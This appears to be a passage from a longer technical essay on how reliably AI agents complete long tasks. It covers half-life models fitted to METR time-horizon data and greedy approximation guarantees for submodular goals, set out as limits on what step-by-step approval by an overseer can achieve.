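If an agent has a constant success rate *p* per step, the number of steps it can complete with probability *q* is ln *q* / ln *p*. At 99% per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Raising the rate to 99.9%, which would look like a negligible improvement on a test of single steps, gives it an even chance of completing 693.

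Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to language models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had tested AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and recorded how long people took to do them. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task. The model also predicts that the task length for 80% success is 0.32 times the length for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.25.

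People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would give 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. The human data also combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

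Differences between tasks can also make the failure rate appear to fall. Suppose half the tasks have a 90% chance of surviving each hour and the other half have a 10% chance. On average, 50% of tasks survive the first hour and 41% survive both the first and second, so the failure rate appears to drop from 50% to 18%, although it is constant within every task. By 2026 Ord had concluded from later fits that agents don't have a constant failure rate and that "their hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on." Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, disputes this inference by proving that the same curve can come from failure rates that fall, stay level or rise within each task.

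METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had been an independent coin toss, only about 3% of the tasks would have had six identical results. GPT-5's failures therefore depend heavily on the task, and a 50% success rate describes most individual tasks poorly.

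Zhao used such repetitions to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task. For five frontier models in METR's first data release, the results were evidence against a constant or falling failure rate, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Human time may be a loose measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily, so minutes are a doubtful substitute for the number of steps.

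Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoided this problem by lengthening a single artificial task. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then supplied words turn by turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but the models' accuracy per step still fell as it went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, later accuracy fell further, and using larger models did not fix this. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, and GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 1,000 steps in one turn. The planted-error result is the most direct evidence here that one error can make the next more likely, though adding numbers is much simpler than the work METR tests.

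Agents can now complete much longer tasks. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The trend is more certain than the task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR's earlier analysis treated human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people would change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

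A model that succeeds on 50% of week-long (40-hour) tasks may reach 99% success only on tasks much shorter than a day. If its failure rate is constant throughout a task, the 99% point is about 35 minutes. If the failure rate declines as the task goes on, the 99% point is even shorter, because more of the failures come early. Hamilton's 2026 fits, which Zhao cites, would put it between roughly 2 and 22 minutes. METR does not measure 99% success directly because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

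### What repair changes

All these products are calculated as if every failure were final. Suppose each step still goes wrong 1% of the time, but somebody notices and repairs a certain share of the errors before they do lasting damage.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing nine out of ten errors helps as much as making one-tenth as many. Repairs still take time, but the delays add up rather than compound. If a 100-step task has about one repaired error, and each takes five extra steps to undo, the task grows by about five steps. This calculation excludes steps that can't be undone and errors that nobody notices.

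Unseen errors are a particular problem for approval because the overseer has already checked the bad step and approved it. An overseer who checks again with the same beliefs will catch a slip of attention but not a mistaken belief about how wiring works. If one error in ten comes from a mistaken belief, the same overseer can get at most 90% of errors repaired, however many times they check, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps stays at 37% or below.

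## Approval of progress: diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

An overseer who can't forecast well can rate progress instead, which is easier. A greedy agent always takes the step with the largest marginal gain. If steps have diminishing returns and none does harm, the agent gets at least 63% of the best value possible with the same number of steps, without looking ahead.

Suppose a charity can open food banks at two of three sites. The north site would reach six households and the south site six others. The central site would reach four of the northern households and three of the southern ones.

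| Site | Households added if opened first | Households added after the central site |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 7 | – |
| North | 6 | 2 |
| South | 6 | 3 |

A charity that chooses sites greedily opens the central site and then the south site, and reaches 10 households. Opening the north and south sites would have reached all 12.

### Monotone and submodular goals

As before, *f* scores a collection of steps, so their order doesn't matter. Let *X* be the set of all available steps, and let *f*(∅) = 0. We write the marginal gain of a step *x* as

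Δ(x | S) = f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S).

The goal *f* is monotone if adding steps never lowers the value, so that f(A) ≤ f(B) whenever *B* contains everything in *A*. It is submodular if a step never adds more to a larger collection than to a smaller one inside it:

Δ(x | A) ≥ Δ(x | B) whenever A ⊆ B and x is not in B.

Coverage is the standard example of diminishing returns in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026). A new food bank reaches at least as many new households when only some of the existing sites are open as when all of them are, because any household the full set misses is also missed by the smaller one. The same holds if each customer uses the best open facility, because a new facility helps a customer only by the amount it improves on the best existing one. Dutta and colleagues also note that a sum of submodular goals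 with non-negative weights is also submodular. An overseer with several such aims can therefore combine them in one rating.

Diminishing returns help a short-sighted agent because a step adds at least as much value now as it would after other steps. A step that would be valuable later therefore already gets a high rating today.

### The bound, line by line

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that an agent that greedily chooses *k* steps gets at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the best value that any *k* steps can reach. Let *S_i* be the first *i* steps the agent takes, and *S\** the best set of at most *k* steps. To prove the bound, they compared the agent's gain from its next step with the gain from adding all of *S\** to *S_i*.

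1. **f(S\*) ≤ f(S\* ∪ S_i).** This uses monotonicity: adding the agent's own steps to the best set does no harm.
2. **f(S\* ∪ S_i) − f(S_i) ≤ the sum of Δ(x | S_i) over the steps x in S\* that the agent has not taken.** This uses submodularity. If the agent added these steps one after another, each would gain at most what it would gain if added to *S_i* directly.
3. **Δ(x | S_i) ≤ f(S_{i+1}) − f(S_i) for each of these steps.** This uses greedy choice. The agent could have taken any of them next, and it took the step with the largest gain.
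4. **The sum is at most k × [f(S_{i+1}) − f(S_i)].** This uses the limit on size: *S\** has at most *k* steps.

Together, the four lines give

f(S\*) − f(S_i) ≤ k × [f(S_{i+1}) − f(S_i)].

Each step therefore closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to the best value, leaving at most 1 − 1/*k* of it. The gap starts at *f*(*S*\*), because *f*(∅) = 0, so after *k* steps it is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* × *f*(*S*\*), which proves the bound.

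The guarantee is 100% for one step, 75% for two and 65% for ten. It falls as the number of steps, *k*, grows, but stays above 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, because (1 − 1/k)^k is always less than 1/e.

For the food banks, the gap starts at 12, so the first site has to add at least 6 households, and it adds 7. That leaves a gap of 5, so the second site has to add at least 2.5, and it adds 3. The bound guarantees 9 households, and the charity reaches 10. The charity could end up with only 9 if the central site served three households from each end of town. All three sites would then tie at 6, and if the charity opened the central site first, the second site would add only 3 more.

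The proof also holds if the agent takes more than *k* steps. With twice as many steps as the plan it is compared against, the agent gets at least 86% of that plan's value, and with five times as many it gets at least 99%. An overseer who can allow extra steps can therefore recover most of the value lost to short-sightedness.

### Steps that overlap only a little

The guarantee improves if steps don't get in each other's way much. Conforti and Cornuéjols measured this in *Submodular set functions, matroids and the greedy algorithm* (1984) with a number they called the total curvature:

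c = 1 − min over x of Δ(x | X \ {x}) / f({x}).

Each step loses some share of its standalone value when it is added after all the others, and *c* is the largest such share. If *c* is 0, the value of a set is the sum of the values of its steps, and greedy choice finds the best set. For *c* above 0, greedy choice gets at least (1 − e^(−c))/c of the best value, which is 91% for *c* = 0.2, 79% for *c* = 0.5 and the familiar 63% for *c* = 1.

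Curvature can be too pessimistic because it counts sets the agent can't choose. In the food bank example it equals 1, because the central site adds nobody once the other two are open, although the charity can't open all three. In *Submodular Optimization Problems and Greedy Strategies*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2019) describe a version that uses only sets the agent is allowed to choose, and that works for some goals. In their example, a manager assigns two people to a task from four whose success probabilities are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The value of a team is the chance that at least one member succeeds. The total curvature is 0.992, which guarantees 75.2% of the best possible value, while the curvature over pairs is 0.9, which guarantees 77.5%. Greedy choice picks the two strongest people, who are the best pair.

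The 1984 article also contains a bound based on a different quantity, greedy curvature, but *A Performance Bound for the Greedy Algorithm* (2024) gives a counterexample to that bound under the original assumptions.

### Settling for a good step instead of the best

An agent may be unable to find the step with the largest gain. *Revisiting the Greedy Approach to Submodular Set Function Maximization* (Goundan and Schulz, 2007) considers tasks where a single step means choosing a complete way to pack a container. There may be so many ways to pack it that finding the best one is itself a hard problem.

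Suppose each step the agent takes gains at least a fraction *a* of the largest gain available. The right-hand side of the proof's third line is then divided by *a*, so each step closes at least *a*/*k* of the gap. Goundan and Schulz show that the agent still gets at least 1 − e^(−a) of the best value. For example, if a gate approves only steps at least half as good as the best one available, then *a* = 0.5 and the agent gets at least 39% of the best value, even if it always proposes the worst step the gate allows.

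Errors of a fixed size behave much as they did with forecasts. With ratings off by up to ε, each step still falls at most 2ε short of the best one, so the total is at least

(1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) × (f(S\*) − 2εk).

The loss again grows in proportion to the number of steps. It matters most late in the task, when the true gains are small and an error of ε can easily exceed them.

### Rules about which steps can go together

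The third line of the proof also assumes that the agent is free to take any step from the best set. Many tasks don't allow this. Suppose a clinic can hire one person for the morning and one for the evening. The morning candidates are Ana, who gives vaccinations, and Ben, who does blood tests. The only evening candidate is Cleo, who also does blood tests. If each service is worth 1, all three candidates have the same rating at first. But if the clinic hires Ben first, Cleo adds nothing and Ana can't be hired, so the total is 1. Hiring Ana and Cleo would have given 2.

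Under a rule like "at most one person per shift", greedy choice always achieves at least half of the best possible value, and the clinic example shows that it can do that badly. The same guarantee holds for any rule that forms a matroid. This means that every subset of an allowed set is also allowed, and that if one allowed set has more steps than another, the agent can always add some step from the larger set to the smaller one and still have an allowed set. With curvature *c*, the guarantee rises to 1/(1 + c). If the steps have to satisfy *p* such rules at once, it falls to 1/(p + 1).

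Accepting a good step instead of the best one loses more value here. If vaccinations are worth 2 and the clinic accepts any candidate with at least half the best rating, it may hire Ben and end with 1 out of a possible 3. Goundan and Schulz use this example to show that if each step only has to reach a fraction a of the best rating, greedy choice can guarantee at most a/(1 + a) of the best possible total.

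A money budget is not a matroid if prices differ. With a budget of 2, an agent can buy one item that costs 2 or two items that cost 1 each, but it can't add either of the cheaper items to the expensive one. Plain greedy choice can then do very badly. With a budget of 100, it will choose one step that costs 100 and adds 1.1 over a hundred steps that cost 1 and add 1 each. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend a dedicated algorithm for budgets.

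### Why 63% is hard to beat

Comparing every possible set would find the best one, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 steps from 100. Feige's *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* proves that no efficient method can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible result on every coverage problem, unless P = NP. (That would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which few computer scientists believe.) For submodular goals in general, the 63% limit doesn't depend on assuming that P ≠ NP. *Separating Coverage and Submodular* (Filmus, Schwartz and Smal, 2024) recounts that any method that learns about *f* only by querying the values of particular sets needs exponentially many queries to guarantee more.

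In the worst cases, an efficient planner who looks ahead can't guarantee more than 63% either, so the missing 37% isn't due only to ignoring the future. In small cases, looking ahead takes little effort and is worthwhile. The charity could have found the best pair of sites by comparing three pairs.

Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied a planner who tries every opening set of *q* steps, continues greedily from each, and keeps the best result. For ten steps, trying every opening pair raises the guarantee from 65% to 73%. With 100 options, this takes 4,950 greedy runs instead of one. They proved that no method with the same order of computation can guarantee more.

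Another way is to approve steps in batches. Liu and colleagues report that an agent that adds steps in *l* equal batches, choosing the best batch each time, gets at least 1 − (1 − 1/l)^l of the best possible value. Twenty steps in two batches of ten would therefore have the same 75% guarantee as two single steps, but the overseer would have to compare an enormous number of batches.

The limit is also less strict when the agent can take a large share of the available steps. Filmus and colleagues show that if it can take half of them, a more elaborate method than greedy choice guarantees 75% for any monotone submodular goal. For coverage, they raise this to 75.33%, a guarantee that is provably impossible for submodular goals in general.

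### Steps that are worth more together

Suppose a town can pay for two things. Half a footbridge is worth nothing, two halves together are worth 10, and each bench is worth 1. The overseer correctly rates half a bridge at 0 and a bench at 1, so the town buys two benches and gets 2 out of a possible 10. If the bridge were worth 1,000, the town would still buy the benches.

The second line of the proof fails here. The two halves add 0 each when the overseer rates them separately, but 10 when the town builds both. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, turned this comparison into a measure, the submodularity ratio γ. It is the smallest value, over all collections *S* and all groups of further steps *T*, of

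(the sum of Δ(x | S) over the steps x in T) / (f(S ∪ T) − f(S)).

A monotone goal is submodular exactly when this ratio never falls below 1. Otherwise, greedy choice still guarantees at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value. For the half-bridges, γ is 0 and so is the guarantee. If each half were instead worth 2 by itself, as a viewing platform, γ would be 4/10 and the guarantee would be 33%. If benches were then worth 2.1 each, the town would still buy two of them and get 4.2 out of a possible 10.

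Das and Kempe wanted to explain why greedy choice works well in statistics, where researchers pick a few variables out of many to predict another. Variables, like half-bridges, can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and earlier theory gave almost no guarantee when they were highly correlated. On the data sets Das and Kempe tested, the submodularity ratio, γ, was much larger than the quantities earlier theory relied on, and it better predicted how well greedy choice performed. Step-by-step approval can therefore still be useful when a goal departs somewhat from diminishing returns. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) combines γ with a form of curvature in one guarantee, which reduces to Conforti and Cornuéjols's when γ is 1.

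If steps only ever reinforce each other, *Greed is Still Good* (2018) gives a guarantee that is easier to calculate. Each step's value alone is divided by what it adds when all the other steps are in place, and the smallest of these ratios is the guaranteed share of the best value. A viewing platform is worth 2 alone and adds 8 as the second half of the bridge, so the guarantee is 25%. A plain half-bridge is worth nothing alone, so the guarantee is again 0.

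The overseer could give partial credit and rate the first half of the bridge at 5. The town would then build the bridge. But this rating depends on a prediction that somebody will pay for the other half, and if the money runs out after one purchase, the town has half a bridge instead of a bench. Approving purchases in pairs would also let the overseer see the bridge's value, but it wouldn't help if the bridge had to be bought in three parts.

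### Steps that spoil others

Suppose a plot has room for ten trees worth 1 each. Paving it for parking is worth 2, but kills any trees there and prevents new ones from growing. The agent may take ten steps. It paves the empty plot first, because 2 is more than 1, and its later steps add nothing. It ends with 2 instead of the 10 it could have had by planting trees.

This goal has diminishing returns. A tree adds 1 to an unpaved plot and 0 to a paved one, and paving adds less the more trees there already are. The first line of the proof fails because the goal is not monotone. Adding the agent's own step to the best set lowers that set's value from 10 to 2. But the agent never takes a step that lowers the value of what already exists. It paves the plot when there are no trees to kill, so an overseer who checks each step for damage would find none.

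*Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (Mualem and Feldman, 2022) measures such harm by *m*, the smallest share of its value that a set of steps can retain when more steps are added. It proves that greedy choice achieves at least m(1 − 1/e) of the best value. For the plot, *m* is 0.2, so the guarantee is about 13% of the best value, and the agent gets 20%.

An agent can do better by not always taking the step with the largest gain. In the random greedy algorithm, the agent lists up to *k* steps with the largest positive gains each turn and takes at most one, choosing each with probability 1/*k*. If the list has fewer than *k* steps, it may take none. On the plot, it has a one-in-ten chance of paving in each of its first two turns. If it plants trees in both, paving no longer adds anything and drops off the list. The agent avoids paving 81% of the time and averages about 5.7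 out of 10. Mualem and Feldman give this method a guarantee of m(1 − 1/e) + (1 − m)/e, which is still 37% when *m* is 0. Dutta and colleagues report that more complicated methods guarantee 40.1% for non-negative submodular goals that need not be monotone. No efficient method can guarantee more than 47.8%.

Subtracting costs from the ratings can have the same effect as harm. *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (2019) gives an example, restated here with contracts. One large contract meets 100 needs and costs 99.4, for a net gain of 0.6. Small contracts each meet one of those needs and cost 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. A greedy agent signs the large contract and then stops, because the small ones would add costs without meeting any new needs. With a limit of 20 contracts, it could have signed 20 small ones for different needs, for a net gain of 10. An overseer who rates progress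 after costs therefore loses the 63% guarantee, even though this seems more careful than ignoring costs.

### What the percentage leaves out

The guarantee is a share of *f*, so it depends on what the overseer counts. The greedy charity misses two northern households, which may be the two that would otherwise go hungry, but *f* counts them like any others. If the overseer knows this, it can give them more weight. Counting one of them as 20 households would make the north site worth 25, and the charity would open it first. Weighted coverage is still submodular, so the theorem still applies. But no weights can express a goal that is met only if all 12 households have food, because then each of the two best sites is worth nothing without the other, like the two halves of the bridge.

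The theorem also doesn't account for harm that the overseer doesn't count. If a food bank puts the only grocer in the district out of business and *f* counts only households with a food bank, *f* is still monotone and the proof is still valid.

The percentage applies to improvements, not to the overall situation. If 100 households already have food and the best plan for two sites would reach 12 more, choosing the sites greedily is guaranteed to reach at least 9 of those 12. This is reassuring if the starting point is good, but the guarantee would be the same during a famine.

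A result with a high total value can also be fragile. *Robust Monotone Submodular Function Maximization* (2015) gives an example that we can picture as a village choosing ten power sources. One generator covers all its needs, and each of ten solar panels covers a tenth. A greedy village buys the generator first because it covers the most. Nothing else can then add anything, so the village may fill the other nine places with equipment that does nothing. Ten panels would also have covered all its needs, and the village would lose only a tenth of its power if one broke, whereas it loses all of its power if the generator breaks.

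## When the order of steps matters and steps limit what can follow

The 63% guarantee applies when a plan's score depends only on which steps it includes, so painting before rewiring scores the same as painting afterwards. In many tasks the order matters. Suppose a team watches two separate areas and can switch on one sensor a day for two days. Sensor A covers 10 square kilometres if switched on the first day and 9 if switched on the second. Sensor B has a weak battery and covers 9 if switched on the first day but only 4.5 if switched on the second. Once on, a sensor keeps the coverage it started with. A greedy team switches on A first because it adds the most coverage that day, and ends up with 14.5 square kilometres in total. Switching on B first would have given 18.

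### Diminishing returns for strings

Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2013), in *String Submodular Functions with Curvature Constraints*, use sensors with decaying coverage to motivate a version of the theory in which order counts. They replace sets of steps with strings, which are ordered and can contain the same step twice. Write M ⊕ N for doing *M* and then *N*, and call *M* a prefix of *N* if *N* begins with *M*. The goal *f* is prefix monotone if continuing never lowers the value:

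f(M ⊕ N) ≥ f(M).

It has diminishing returns if a step *a* never adds more later in a string than it would have added earlier:

f(M ⊕ a) − f(M) ≥ f(N ⊕ a) − f(N) whenever M is a prefix of N.

The sensors meet both conditions, but they would fail the second if they improved over time. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a series of noisy measurements, where the information gained has diminishing returns exactly when the noise never falls from one measurement to the next. If the instrument is improving, a measurement can be worth more tomorrow than today, and today's rating doesn't account for that increase.

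### The proof again, with a new premise

Let *G_i* be the first *i* steps the greedy agent takes, and *O* the best string of *k* steps. The earlier proof carries over to strings, with the same guarantee, except that its first line becomes a new premise:

f(O) ≤ f(G_i ⊕ O).

For sets, the first line followed from monotonicity, because the order in which the agent's steps and the best set are combined doesn't matter. Prefix monotonicity covers only steps added at the end, and here the agent's steps come first. The first line is therefore a separate assumption that carrying out the whole best plan after the agent's existing steps would be at least as good as carrying out the plan alone.

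The sensors violate this premise. After A, the plan "B, then A" brings the total to 10 + 4.5 + 0 = 14.5 instead of 18. Switching on A affects B only by using up the first day, but that is enough to lower the total. By luck, the team still gets 81% of the best value, more than the 75% that the theorem would guarantee for two steps.

A list of film recommendations shows how greedy choice, which picks the film that adds the most at each step, can fail when order matters. One viewer looks only at the first title and likes only film Y. Another looks at two titles and likes only film X. Either film in first place satisfies one viewer, so greedy choice may pick X. The first viewer then leaves, and adding Y second satisfies no one else. Putting Y first and X second would have satisfied both viewers. Greedy choice therefore gets only 50% of the best possible result, even though the goal has diminishing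 returns and is prefix monotone, meaning that adding a film to the end of the list never makes the result worse.

Alaei, Makhdoumi and Malekian (2010), in *Maximizing Sequence-Submodular Functions and its Application to Online Advertising*, had obtained the 63% guarantee from a stronger assumption, that deleting steps anywhere in a string never raises its value. Zhang and colleagues need the premise only for the agent's own steps and one best plan. Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2022), in *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations*, object that conditions of this kind don't suit ranked lists at all, since they would mean that putting a film nobody likes at the top never loses a viewer. They propose a different condition, for any opening *A*, any continuation *B* and any two steps *s* and *s′*:

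f(A ⊕ s) − f(A) ≥ f(A ⊕ s ⊕ B) − f(A ⊕ s′ ⊕ B).

The left side is the immediate gain from *s*, and the right side is what the finished list would lose if *s′* replaced *s*. So a step can never matter more to the final result than its rating indicates. The room fails this test because opening the walls scores −1 right away, but painting instead leaves the household 2 worse off in the end.

Under this condition, the greedy agent gets at least half of the best possible value. Suppose we replace the steps of the best list one at a time, from the front, with the greedy agent's steps. Each replacement lowers the value by at most the immediate gain of the step removed, which is no larger than the gain of the greedy step that replaces it. The total loss, f(O) − f(G_k), is therefore at most f(G_k). The example of the two films shows that no better guarantee is possible.

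### How badly earlier steps spoil the plan

If the best plan keeps a share α of its value after the agent's earlier steps, the proof still works with αf(O) in place of f(O), so the guarantee is multiplied by α. *Robust Sequence Submodular Maximization* (2020) calls a general version of this property α-backward monotonicity. For the sensors, α is 14.5/18, or about 0.81, so the guarantee drops from 75% to about 60%.

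Zhang and colleagues measure the damage relative to what the earlier steps earned. Their backward curvature, σ, is the largest value, over all strings *N* of at most *k* steps, of

1 − [f(N ⊕ O) − f(O)] / f(N).

This is the share of its own value that *N* loses when the best plan follows it. At 0, *N* adds its full value on top of the plan. At 1, it adds nothing but does no harm, and above 1 it makes the plan worse. For σ up to *k*, greedy choice gets at least

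(1/σ) × (1 − (1 − σ/k)^k)

of the best value. For the films σ is 2, which gives exactly the 50% that the service achieves. For the sensors, the proof only needs the loss from the step the team really takes. Sensor A earns 10 and costs the plan 3.5, so σ is 1.35 and the guarantee is 66%.

Forward curvature, ε, is the largest share of its value that a later string of steps loses because of the steps before it, measured after each of the agent's first *k* − 1 steps. Greedy choice gets at least 1 − ε of the best value, but this guarantee is often useless. For example, switching on sensor A a second time adds nothing, so ε is 1 and the guarantee is 0.

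A third curvature relaxes the assumption of diminishing returns by allowing one step to multiply the gain from another by up to η. If earlier steps don't spoil the best plan, the guarantee for ten steps is 65% when η is 1, 48% when η is 1.1, and about 1% when η is 2.

Forecast approval also fits into this theory. *A General Framework for Bounding Approximate Dynamic Programming Schemes* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent that follows forecasts is greedy for a different objective, the rewards so far plus the forecast of the rest. The paper bounds the agent's performance without assuming diminishing returns, provided that this objective agrees with the true one at the end and that no step lowers it. The second requirement is strict because it covers bad steps as well as good ones. For example, with the cable laid, an accurate forecast for the room is 9, and hanging a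 sheet over the mess violates the requirement by lowering the forecast to −3.

### Guarantees calculated from the run itself

Calculating a curvature can mean checking an enormous number of strings, some of them longer than the task allows. Van Over, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An Improved Greedy Curvature Bound in Finite-Horizon String Optimization*, found a bound that an overseer can calculate as the greedy agent works, but they still assumed diminishing returns for all strings. Li, Van Over and colleagues (2024), in *On Bounds for Greedy Schemes in String Optimization based on Greedy Curvatures*, replaced that assumption with two weaker ones:

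- The *i*-th step of the best plan is still available to the agent when it chooses its own *i*-th step.
- Each step of the best plan adds no more in its place than it would have added as the very first step.

The value of the best plan is then at most the sum of its steps' standalone values. The overseer doesn't know those steps, but can replace each one's value with the highest standalone value among the steps available to the agent at that point. Dividing the agent's result by the sum of these highest values gives the fraction of the best plan's value that the agent is guaranteed to have achieved.

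In the paper's example, a manager assigns three of five people to successive stages of a task, and each person's chance of success depends on the stage. The greedy team succeeds with probability 42.2%. The three highest standalone chances are 20%, 18% and 16%, which add up to 54%, so the greedy team is guaranteed to be at least 78% as good as the best one. An older bound based on greedy curvature guarantees only 59%. Both bounds understate the greedy team's performance, because it is the best team.

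*A Performance Bound for the Greedy Algorithm* weakens the second assumption further, requiring only that the best plan be worth no more than the sum of its steps' standalone values. If every step is available at the start and the agent can take each only once, the overseer can bound the best plan's value by adding up the *k* largest standalone values. For the sensors, this gives a guarantee of 14.5/(10 + 9), or 76%, which is better than any of the curvatures provided. The two halves of the footbridge fail the assumption because they are worth more together than separately. An overseer therefore has to know something about the task before trusting the guarantee, because the overseer can't learn from the run what an untried combination would be worth.

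The same paper contains the counterexample to the proof of Conforti and Cornuéjols's disputed bound from 1984. Let *c′* be the largest share of its standalone value that any step not yet taken has lost by the agent's last turn. Under the bound, greedy choice achieves at least 1 − c′(k − 1)/k of the best value. Greedy choice still finds the best set in the counterexample, so the paper leaves open whether the bound is true.

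The food bank example shows that it is false. Suppose there are also two remote sites, each reaching one household that no other site reaches, and the charity can open four sites. It opens the central site (7 households), then the south (3 more), the north (2 more) and a remote one (1 more), reaching 13 in total. Before the last turn, only the remote sites are unopened and neither has lost any value, so *c′* is 0 and the bound implies that the result is the best possible. But the north, the south and both remote sites would have reached 14. The bound doesn't account for the overlap because all of the overlap is among sites the charity had already opened.

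### When a step closes off others

In all these examples, the agent could still take the steps of the best plan, even if those steps had lost value. Now suppose an agent collects items in a maze with two branches and no way back. The left branch has an item worth 2 at its entrance and then a dead end. The right branch has ten items worth 1 each, one per step. A greedy agent goes left and gets 2 out of a possible 10. If the right branch had a thousand items and the agent had time to collect them, a greedy agent would still go left.

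The values here add, so no step reduces the value of another. The proof fails at its third line because, after the first step, the agent can't take any step of the best plan. The rules of the maze also don't form a matroid, since nothing from the ten-item route can be added to the dead end.

An overseer who overlooked the condition about available steps would calculate the guarantee from the run by adding up only what was available to the agent along the way. The sum and the agent's result would both be 2, so the overseer would wrongly conclude that the agent had done as well as possible.

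An evasive target can cause similar problems even when no step leads to a dead end. In a tracking task from *Optimal Control with Natural Images* (2024), costs add up over time and the target responds to the tracker. A greedy tracker's total cost is twice the minimum in one version of the task and *N* − 1 times the minimum in another, where *N* reflects the size of the task.

*New Polyhedral and Algorithmic Results on Greedoids* (2018) gives a small example in which an agent can always finish, but an early choice rules out the cheapest way to do so. In a version restated as jobs, the agent has to do three of four: *x*, priced at 3; *y*, priced at 2; and *u* and *z*, which are free. It can start with *x* or *y*, *u* has to follow *x* directly, and *z* has to come third. Each job costs its own price plus the prices of the jobs it depends on. A greedy agent starts with *y* because it is cheaper,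 then has to do *x* and *z*, for a total cost of 2 + 3 + 5 = 10. Doing *x*, *u* and then *z* would have cost 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The example disproves an earlier published claim that greedy choice is optimal for problems of this kind.

An overseer who forecasts can solve the maze easily by working backwards from the ends of the branches. The overseer then rates going left at 2 and going right at 10. When rewards add and the number of states is manageable, Bellman's equation makes this calculation efficient. The calculation becomes much harder if the rewards also overlap.

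### Diminishing returns in a world with states

Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that move between states and earn a monotone submodular reward for the set of states they visit. In one example, a drone surveys gorilla nests. Flying over the same nests again adds no reward, and each move can only take the drone to a nearby place.

Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed share of the best value for all such tasks. The share it can guarantee must shrink almost as fast as 1 divided by the logarithm of the best value, even if the outcomes of actions aren't random. The proof translates a known hard problem into this setting: finding a route of limited length that visits the most valuable combination of places.

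The theorem applies to planners who look ahead as well as to greedy ones. Ideal forecasts would still lead the agent to the best result, but the value of a place now depends on everywhere the agent has been, so the overseer would need a separate forecast for each possible history. The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the task.

Prajapat and colleagues recover the 63% guarantee by removing most of the restrictions on movement. In their ε-bandit task, for each state, one action leads there from anywhere with probability 1 − ε and otherwise leads to a random other state, so no step limits what can follow. (This ε is the chance of missing the intended state and is unrelated to forward curvature.) An existing optimisation method achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best value, and any policy that small adjustments can't improve achieves at least half. When ε is 0, the agent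 can choose which states to visit, much as the charity chose its sites.

For general tasks, they propose a learning algorithm called SubPO, which makes an action more or less likely according to the sum of the marginal gains from that step and all later ones. They describe it as greedily maximising marginal gains, but it is not myopic. In the maze, it would credit going left with 2 and going right with 10, while a myopic learner would credit them with 2 and 1.

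This explains how SubPO can have a guarantee where greedy choice has none. If the reward has curvature *c* and the policy stores a separate choice for every state, SubPO achieves at least a fraction 1 − *c* of the best possible value. In the maze, *c* is 0, so SubPO becomes an ordinary method for additive rewards, which finds the best policy under mild conditions. The guarantee disappears as *c* approaches 1. Values near 1 are common in coverage tasks, where visiting a place can add no reward once the agent has seen its surroundings.

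The experiments compare SubPO with an otherwise identical learner that gets each state's standalone value at every visit. Both learners count later rewards, so the comparison isolates the effect of scoring steps by their marginal gains. On the gorilla survey, the second learner kept returning to one dense area. On a simulated racetrack, where the reward was the area the car had seen, it stopped near the start, while SubPO learned to drive the track. In a building with two rooms joined by a corridor, SubPO mostly explored one side when its policy could use only the current position and time. A version whose policy could use its past positions learned to explore both rooms.

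Greedy choice can still be useful in such a task if it is made over something other than time, such as the members of a team. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward*, consider a team of drones whose reward at each moment is the number of objects they cover together. Their algorithm plans for one drone at a time, giving each the plan that adds most to what the earlier drones are expected to cover. When the algorithm knows how the drones move, the team gets at least half of the best possible total reward, minus a small sampling error.

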